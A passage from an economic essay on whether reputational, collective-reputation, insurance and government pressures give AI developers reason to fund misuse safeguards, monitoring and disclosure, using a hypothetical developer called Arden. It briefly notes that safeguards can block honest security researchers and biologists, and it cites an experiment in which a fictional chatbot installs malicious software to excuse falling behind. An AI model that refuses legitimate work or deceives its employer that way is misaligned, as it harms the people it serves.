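The $20 billion brand loss may itself be too high. Economists usually estimate reputational loss from how far a company's share price falls on bad news, after subtracting the fines and other legal costs that investors expect. Such studies have found that the size of the loss depends heavily on who was hurt.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that the shares of companies that broke environmental laws fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and the first report of an allegation reduced a company's share value by 1.69% on average. After the researchers excluded cases that first became public at settlement, lost reputation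 made up about a fifth of the fall, an amount that was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The same researchers had earlier found that lost reputation accounted for more than 90% of the penalty for fraud. The victims of a company's fraud are often people who do business with it, and they can stop doing so. But people who live beside a polluted river may never have bought anything from the polluter, and its customers can keep buying from it without harm to themselves.

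Two later studies support this explanation. One of them, *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019), repeated the analysis with more recent cases added and again found no significant loss of reputation on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market value, so they were not compensating for the lack of reputational loss.

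*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) draws on unusually clear evidence from Britain. In the United States, news of an investigation tends to come out over several years, which makes it hard to separate lost reputation from expected fines. British financial regulators at the time normally said nothing until they had finished, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. After excluding cases that had leaked beforehand, the researchers found that companies lost nearly nine times as much through reputation as they paid in fines, but only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When it had hurt third parties, such as the victims of money laundering, share prices did not react. In a VoxEU column, the researchers concluded that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties.

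Most victims of a cyber or biological attack would be third parties too. The freight company may never have bought anything from Arden, and Arden's customers could keep using its model without fearing that it would steal their contracts. If the brand loss were $2 billion instead of $20 billion, the safeguard would save Arden at most $40 million a year, even if it were blamed after every attack, so better tracing could not make the safeguard worth its cost.

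Customers have a reason to pay for some kinds of safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms. One example is a travel agency whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice. The agency would suffer for the mistake, so it will pay a higher fee for a safer model. This gives the developer a reason to invest in safety even if its own reputation is never at stake. It may still invest too little, because the fees do not fully reward it for the benefits. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. The travel agency has little reason to help pay to prevent a stranger from using the AI model to write malware.

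AI developers may also suffer more than polluters did. More than a billion people use AI, so a large attack would almost certainly hurt some of the developer's own customers. If the developer advertised its model as safe, customers may see a serious case of misuse as a broken promise. Other businesses may also leave to protect their own names, even if the misuse didn't harm them. Advertisers, for example, may not want their brands to appear beside exploitative images. Gizmodo quotes a prospectus warning that Grok's ability to create such images could lead to a "user or advertiser backlash".

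The older studies may also be a poor guide to a catastrophe. The environmental cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied ended in 2000, before social media, and most pollution does not kill hundreds of people at once. But Armour and colleagues also found that larger companies lost proportionally less reputation, so public anger may not be enough to discipline developers worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

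### When the whole industry takes the blame

If the public knows that an attacker used AI but not which model, every developer may suffer. Something similar happened to German car makers in 2015, when Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, found that the scandal reduced the other German manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6%, and that the value buyers placed on their vehicles fell by an average of $2,057. An earlier version of the study put the lost sales in the United States at about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to its German rivals, which offset part of the loss. Some of the loss came from buyers avoiding diesel engines, but the main cause was damage to a reputation that the companies shared.

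People may generalise from one AI's misconduct more readily than from one person's. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two experiments with about 700 participants each. In the first, participants read about a workplace assistant, either a person or a chatbot. Some read that the assistant had deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind. This lowered their opinion of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind, whether human or AI. In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, and participants also rated all humans or all AIs. The misconduct lowered their opinion of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but not of humans in general when it was a person.

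The experiments measured moral opinions of an imaginary assistant, which may have little effect on what people buy. The chatbot in the story also acted on its own, whereas people can blame the criminal when a criminal uses a model. Research that Manoli and colleagues cite found that people blamed service robots less for mistakes than they blamed the firms using them. If a model is inside somebody else's product, people might similarly blame the product's maker, as many headlines about the Aur0ra hackers did.

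The calculation can also include shared blame. Suppose the public learns that AI took part in an attack but nobody identifies the model, and five equal developers share a $20 billion loss. With the figures for an ordinary attack, the probability of this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, where the second number is now the chance that identification fails. The result is again 0.105. Arden's share of the loss is $4 billion, so the safeguard saves it another $8.4 million a year, for a total of about $50 million. The safeguard also saves the other four developers a combined $33.6 million a year, though they pay nothing for it.

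Shared reputation thus gives Arden some reason to prevent attacks that nobody will trace to it, but four-fifths of the benefit goes to its rivals. Each developer would therefore prefer that another pay for prevention. Shared reputation also gives each developer a reason to care about the others' safeguards, which may help explain why Anthropic shares information about attackers with competitors. If the five developers split the cost of a safeguard that protected all their models, together they could capture the whole benefit of protecting their shared reputation. This agreement would be hard to enforce if members could hide how much misuse they had found.

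When the public can't tell developers apart, a careful developer also has little chance of winning customers from a careless one, because someone who decides that all AI is dangerous won't switch from one model to another. More accurate tracing would help by letting the careful developer show that an attacker had used someone else's model.

### Whether it pays to look for misuse and disclose it

In the model so far, q is fixed, but a safeguard can change it. Monitoring leaves extra evidence against the developer because it requires keeping records of conversations, while a filter that refuses dangerous requests need not leave any.

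Suppose Arden faces a 10% chance of a serious attack each year. Without monitoring, q is 0.105 and the expected brand loss is 0.10 × 0.105 × $20 billion, or $210 million a year. Monitoring would cut the chance of an attack to 8%, but the extra records would raise q to 0.15. The expected brand loss would then be $240 million a year, which is $30 million more than without monitoring, even before counting the cost of the monitoring itself. In this example, monitoring increases the expected brand loss if it raises q above about 0.13.

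Arden could damage its reputation further by announcing the cases it found, and the Takshashila Institution warned that competitors that stay silent avoid this damage. The damage would be greatest for a developer that was good at finding attackers and honest about what it found.

Disclosure could also reduce the damage from each incident, since customers may forgive a developer that discovers an attack, stops it and explains what happened. If announcing its own cases halved Arden's brand loss to $10 billion, the expected loss with monitoring would fall to $120 million, which is $90 million less than without monitoring. The result depends on how much disclosure reduces blame. Headlines crediting Anthropic with catching attackers suggest that it can do so considerably, but those cases involved no known deaths, and a developer could not count on the same reception if it announced that its model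 had helped to kill people.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that openness can be a commercial advantage. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of a company's risk management can reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. They also point out that following industry custom is not always a defence in American courts. In a 1932 case, a court found fault with a tugboat that lost its cargo and had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had no radio, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo. A developer might likewise be unable to excuse its lack of useful records by showing that its rivals kept none.

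That argument is stronger for some kinds of openness than for others. A cautious lawyer could recommend keeping a record of tests and safety decisions, because it can show that the developer took care. The same lawyer could recommend publishing as little as possible of any list of attacks, because it shows when that care was not enough.

If every developer had to disclose misuse, those that stay silent would lose most of their advantage over those that report it. When Anthropic published its September 2026 report, it said it had "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse" and urged competitors to identify and prevent similar abuse, according to the radio station WDBO. Anthropic would benefit commercially if they followed its example, though the appeal may still be sincere. The Takshashila Institution supports a database to which companies could report incidents without fear of penalties.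 Removing legal penalties would encourage reporting, but a public database would still expose companies to bad publicity, and customers could not use a confidential one to compare developers.

### Pressure that needs less proof

Employees can hurt a developer without waiting for all four steps. They may know of attacks that the public never hears about, so they don't need the third step. They can also act on a general fear about AI. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. A developer that competes for a small number of expert staff has reason to take such warnings seriously. However, the warning concerned the whole industry's direction, so it is weak evidence that employees would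 resign because a criminal had misused a model.

Insurers can put pressure on a developer before any attack occurs by charging more or refusing cover if its safeguards look poor. According to research cited by Kierans and colleagues, insurers and credit rating agencies increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not only by whether they obey the rules. But an insurer pays for an attack only if somebody links the attack to the insured company and makes a successful claim, so failures of tracing should lower premiums as well as weaken the deterrent effect of reputation. Insurers may also be unable to cover the largest losses. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the amount of insurance available to it, even though the harm could be greater.

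Governments can act faster than courts and with less evidence. Several American states began investigating OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, before any judge had considered the case. Governments are also large customers. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Nolan writes that Anthropic later warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, however the courts ruled. The company thought customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

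That dispute arose because Anthropic had refused to let the government use Claude for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer can therefore lose business by restricting its model as well as by failing to restrict it. Safeguards against attackers may also lose a developer business, because they sometimes block honest security researchers and biologists. In Arden's catastrophe case, the safeguard saved $184 million a year and cost $100 million. If it also drove away customers worth more than $84 million a year in profit, Arden would be better off without it, even after a full investigation had become likely.
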